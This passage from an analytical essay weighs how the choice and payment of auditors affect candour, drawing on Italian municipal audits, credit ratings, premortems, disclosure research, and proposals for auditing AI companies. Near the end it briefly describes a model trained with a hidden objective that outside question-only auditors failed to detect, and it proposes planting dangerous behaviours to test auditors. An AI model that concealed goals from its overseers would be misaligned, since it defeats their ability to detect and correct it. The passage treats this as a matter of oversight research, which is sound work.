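An Italian reform helps to separate the effect of choosing an auditor from the effect of paying one. Professional auditors must check every Italian municipality's budget, and until 2011 the mayor in effect chose them. The national government, worried about local debt, then replaced this with a lottery, but kept the rules on auditors' pay and duties the same. Each municipality switched when its current auditor's three-year term ended, between 2012 and 2015. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) uses this staggered timing to compare municipalities that had switched with those still waiting.

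Municipalities with auditors chosen by lot increased their net budget surplus by 8% and their debt repayments by 9%. They didn't cut spending, and the money came mainly from collecting more property tax from people who had been avoiding it. Before selection by lot, 31% of auditors lived in the municipality they checked and 7% shared a surname with a local politician, and both figures fell to about 1% afterward.

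The effect was larger where the previous auditor had been in a first term and the mayor could still reappoint them. Vannutelli describes this evidence as suggestive, but it fits the idea that the prospect of more work makes auditors lenient. If so, a sponsor could keep paying for a risk assessment and still get a more candid one by giving up the choice of assessor. However, the study measured budgets rather than hazards, and some of the improvement may have come from better advice, since these auditors also advised municipalities on their finances.

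Mayors did not all accept the change. In 2019, large municipalities won back the right to choose the head of their audit committee.

### Changing who pays for credit ratings

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors want an accurate rating, but the issuer, the company that sells the bond, wants a high one because it can then pay less interest. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970. Its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until July 1974, when it also began charging issuers. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds from 1971 to 1978.

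While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. A stronger economy could not easily explain this, because it would have raised Moody's ratings as well. The rise averaged about a fifth of a rating category, which Jiang and colleagues estimate saved the issuer $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

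Higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate, though. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) re-examined the same switches and found that agencies paid by issuers became better at predicting default than agencies paid by investors. Its explanation is that a contract with the issuer gives the agency access to private information. For example, a company might show its agency a profitable contract it had not yet announced, which would give the agency a good reason to raise the rating.

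This is hard to reconcile completely with the evidence of bias. Ratings rose for weaker companies, which had the most to gain from a lenient agency, but private information may also matter most for these companies. S&P may have both learned more about its customers and become more lenient toward them.

Changing the payer can also replace one bias with another. An investor who pays for a credit rating may have bet against the company and want it downgraded. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarizes an experiment in which the client's investment position biased participants' ratings. The bias was weaker when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could presumably spot an inaccurate rating.

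### Asking people to explain a failure

A sponsor can also change the question, for example by running a premortem, a technique that the psychologist Gary Klein popularized. A leader briefs a team on a plan, then asks them to imagine that it has failed spectacularly. Everyone writes down reasons for the failure, the team shares them one at a time, and the project manager uses the list to improve the plan. Because raising problems is part of the task, people can do it without seeming disloyal.

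Klein gives an example from a military project to write software for planning air campaigns. During the premortem, a team member who had been silent until then pointed out that the software would run too slowly on the laptops officers used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that would fix this but had been reluctant to mention it.

Collins, in *The premortem*, calls the academic literature thin and reviews three experiments:

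| Experiment | What people did | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) | Explained an event as though it had certainly happened, or as though it might happen | About 30% more reasons when it was certain |
| Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) | 178 students assessed a plan for a flu outbreak using one of five methods | Premortems lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons |
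| Gallop and Bischoff (2016) | Teams drawn from 101 programme managers and engineers looked for risks in adding a new fuse to a torpedo | Premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible than brainstorming teams did |

Mitchell and her colleagues did not check whether the extra reasons were any good. Klein's 2007 article on premortems nevertheless cites their result as a 30% increase in the ability to *correctly* identify reasons, a discrepancy Collins points out. A team that lists 13 reasons instead of 10 gains nothing if the three new ones are far-fetched.

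The flu experiment measured students' confidence, and lowering confidence is useful only if it was too high. After students thought of solutions, their confidence rose most in the premortem group. They may have improved the plan, or having an answer to each problem they had listed may have made them feel safe from problems they had not listed.

The torpedo experiment is the most relevant, because a panel of senior academics judged the risks without knowing which technique each team had used. The scenario came from a real project, and premortem teams were more likely to identify the unexpected problems that had occurred in it. But there were only about 20 teams, with four to six people in each. The panel also gave credit only to risks that scored well on creativity. Many serious hazards are mundane, so a team might have scored poorly for an accurate warning such as "nobody will maintain the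 valve".

A premortem has another weakness when the sponsor's interests differ from the public's. Participants explain why an imagined project failed, but a product can succeed and still injure people. A team explaining a commercial failure at Exxon, for instance, might never have mentioned the climate. The leader could instead ask the team to imagine that the product sold very well and that ten years later a court found it had harmed thousands of people. No experiment appears to have compared these two instructions.

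### Appointed and genuine dissenters

Some organizations appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the group's preferred plan. This helps somewhat. In a 1986 experiment by David Schweiger and colleagues, groups with a devil's advocate made better recommendations about a business case than groups that sought agreement. But the agreement-seeking groups were happier with the process and keener to work together again, which may be why managers do not use devil's advocates more often.

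People who truly disagree seem to help more than people assigned to play devil's advocate. In studies published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that genuine dissenters stimulated more original thinking, and that a devil's advocate could even prompt people to think of new arguments for what they already believed. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues reported in 2002 that groups whose members really disagreed looked for information in a more balanced way than groups with an appointed critic.

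This may be because everyone knows that the devil's advocate is playing a part and will stop when the meeting ends. A company that appoints one can tell its board that it considered the objections, even if nobody took them seriously. Including a few people who already doubt the technology is probably more effective, much as Tichy recommends mixed panels for Delphi surveys. But the sponsor will find them less pleasant to work with, and can leave them out next time if it dislikes what they say.

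### Disclosing who paid

Disclosure is the most common remedy for conflicts of interest, because it is cheap and leaves everyone's funding in place. It depends on readers discounting biased advice by about the right amount. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in a 2005 experiment in which people guessed the value of coins in a jar they saw only briefly and from a distance. Each person received a suggestion from an adviser who could look at the jar closely.

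Advisers who earned more when the guess was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more when the guess was high suggested about $20 if the guesser did not know about this incentive, and about $24 if the guesser did. Guessers allowed for only some of the exaggeration, so their guesses were less accurate when the incentive was disclosed than when it was not. Advisers may have exaggerated more after disclosure because they felt free to do so once guessers had been warned, or because they expected guessers to discount their advice.

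Disclosure can work better when advisers are able to avoid the conflict. In experiments that Sunita Sah and Loewenstein published in 2014, advisers who had to disclose any conflict of interest often chose not to have one when they could. A toxicologist might similarly refuse a small consulting fee if it would appear beside her name on every paper, but an employee of the company that makes the product cannot avoid the conflict this way.

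Readers also struggle to judge how much a disclosure should matter. In a 2012 experiment, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues sent American doctors summaries of invented drug trials. The doctors had less confidence in a trial if the summary named a drug company as its funder, even when the trial was rigorous. By contrast, in a randomized trial published in 2019, Leslie John and colleagues found that telling a medical journal's peer reviewers about authors' conflicts of interest had no detectable effect on how they rated the papers.

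Disclosure is still useful, because nobody could have compared studies of passive smoking by funder without knowing who the funders were. But a reader who learns that a company paid for a report still does not know which hazards the author left out.

### Internal and third-party audits of AI companies

Proposals for checking AI companies differ in how much control the company keeps over its auditors. It keeps the most when the auditors are internal. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* describes a team that reports directly to the board instead of to the managers whose work it checks. The team can consist of employees, an outside firm, or outside specialists working under an internal head. According to the paper, the mixed arrangement has advantages because the internal head can control which specialists see the most sensitive information.

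The company pays for all three versions, and the board approves the audit plan. An internal auditor could have helped at Nokia, where top managers did not know how late their software was. One would have made less difference at Exxon, whose senior managers already had the warming projections. Reporting to the board protects a finding from middle managers, but not from a company that would prefer the public not to know about it.

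The paper also compares what internal auditors could examine. Tests of a model's behaviour give the most direct evidence of danger, but they are expensive and soon out of date because people keep finding new ways around safeguards. Governance audits cost less and stay valid for longer. They would also cover things that no test of the model can reveal, such as whether staff warnings reach someone who can stop a release.

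In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose audits by independent organizations with access to non-public information, including training processes, governance records and interviews with staff. They define four levels of assurance, ranging from one where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them to one where auditors could rule out material deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level for all developers of the most advanced AI, and the next one soon for those closest to the state of the art. The two highest levels are not yet feasible, so for now any audit will involve some trust in the company.

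Developers currently have a lot of influence over the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use confidential information. To reduce this influence, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and they want a waiting period for people who move between a developer and an auditor. They also propose standard contract terms to stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor, and a separate body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They call for urgent work on payment models that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they check, but do not settle on one in their main recommendations.

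The table sets these proposals beside the Indian and Italian arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant |
| Gujarat, trial | Researchers, at random | A central pool |
| Gujarat since 2015 | Software, at random | The plant, at a fixed cost |
| Italian municipalities after 2012 | A lottery | The municipality, within national limits |
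| Internal audit of an AI company | The company, with oversight by its board | The company |
| Proposed third-party audit of an AI company | Not settled, but standard terms would limit shopping for auditors | Not settled |

Several of the paper's many authors work for organizations such as METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate AI systems and could gain from greater demand for audits. An auditor's support for auditing is weaker evidence than a company's would be, though that does not make the proposal wrong.

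The closest equivalent to the Gujarat trial would have all large developers pay into a fund, a regulator assign auditors at random, and a second team repeat some of the tests. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms took part in the first year and all measured the same pollutants by the same methods. Few organizations can test an advanced AI model for dangerous abilities, and one that is good at assessing biological risks may know little about cyberattacks. A regulator could instead draw auditors from a short list for each type of risk, or let the company reject one name, though a right to reject would give the company back some influence.

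### What European and Californian rules require

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, but does not generally require them to hire an outside evaluator. Developers can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply. Signatories agree to have independent external evaluators test their models for serious risks, unless a model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, or the company searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. The company still chooses these evaluators, but the European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

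California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, is weaker on outside evaluation. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and when they release a new model they must say how far outside evaluators were involved. The act sets no minimum for outside evaluation. An earlier bill would have required yearly independent audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

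Both jurisdictions protect some whistleblowers. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected staff from retaliation if they report breaches of the AI Act through the proper channels. California's act protects employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

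Those limits leave out many hazards and many people. A designer who thinks a chatbot is making lonely users lonelier probably falls outside both, and would have to rely on California's more general employment laws. The act also requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to whoever used it, and tell senior officers and directors about reports at least quarterly. The updates could matter as much as the anonymity, because people stop reporting hazards when nobody responds.

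### Access, expertise and rewards for alarm

The main objection to independent auditors is that they may know less. Credit rating agencies, for example, may have predicted defaults better once issuers paid them and shared private information. In a 2025 exercise, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's inner workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send it questions, did not. With four teams and one model, this is only an illustration, but it suggests that an independent auditor without such access could easily issue a clean report on a dangerous system.

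Access does not have to depend on the company's goodwill, though. The Kansas laboratory could not get its construction money until the outside reviewers had finished, so the department had a strong reason to cooperate. A regulator could delay a model's release until auditors had the records they needed. This would slow the developer down, and each additional person with access to a model's inner workings makes theft or a leak somewhat more likely.

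Outside auditors can also overstate hazards. Their reputation may depend on finding something, and a charity that pays for audits because it fears AI may prefer worrying results, which would be a form of white hat bias. In Gujarat, the bonus rewarded accuracy rather than the number of violations found. Paying auditors 5,000 rupees per violation would have given them a reason to exaggerate, and the regulator might have closed clean factories.

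Paying for accuracy requires somebody to find out the truth, which is much harder for future hazards than for smoke. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman that could help. Whoever employs the monitor secretly changes something at random and checks whether the monitor reports it. A regulator could give auditors a mixture of ordinary models and models with a deliberately added dangerous behaviour, then count the hazards they missed and the false alarms they raised. An auditor who found nine of ten planted faults might still miss a kind of hazard that nobody had thought to plant.
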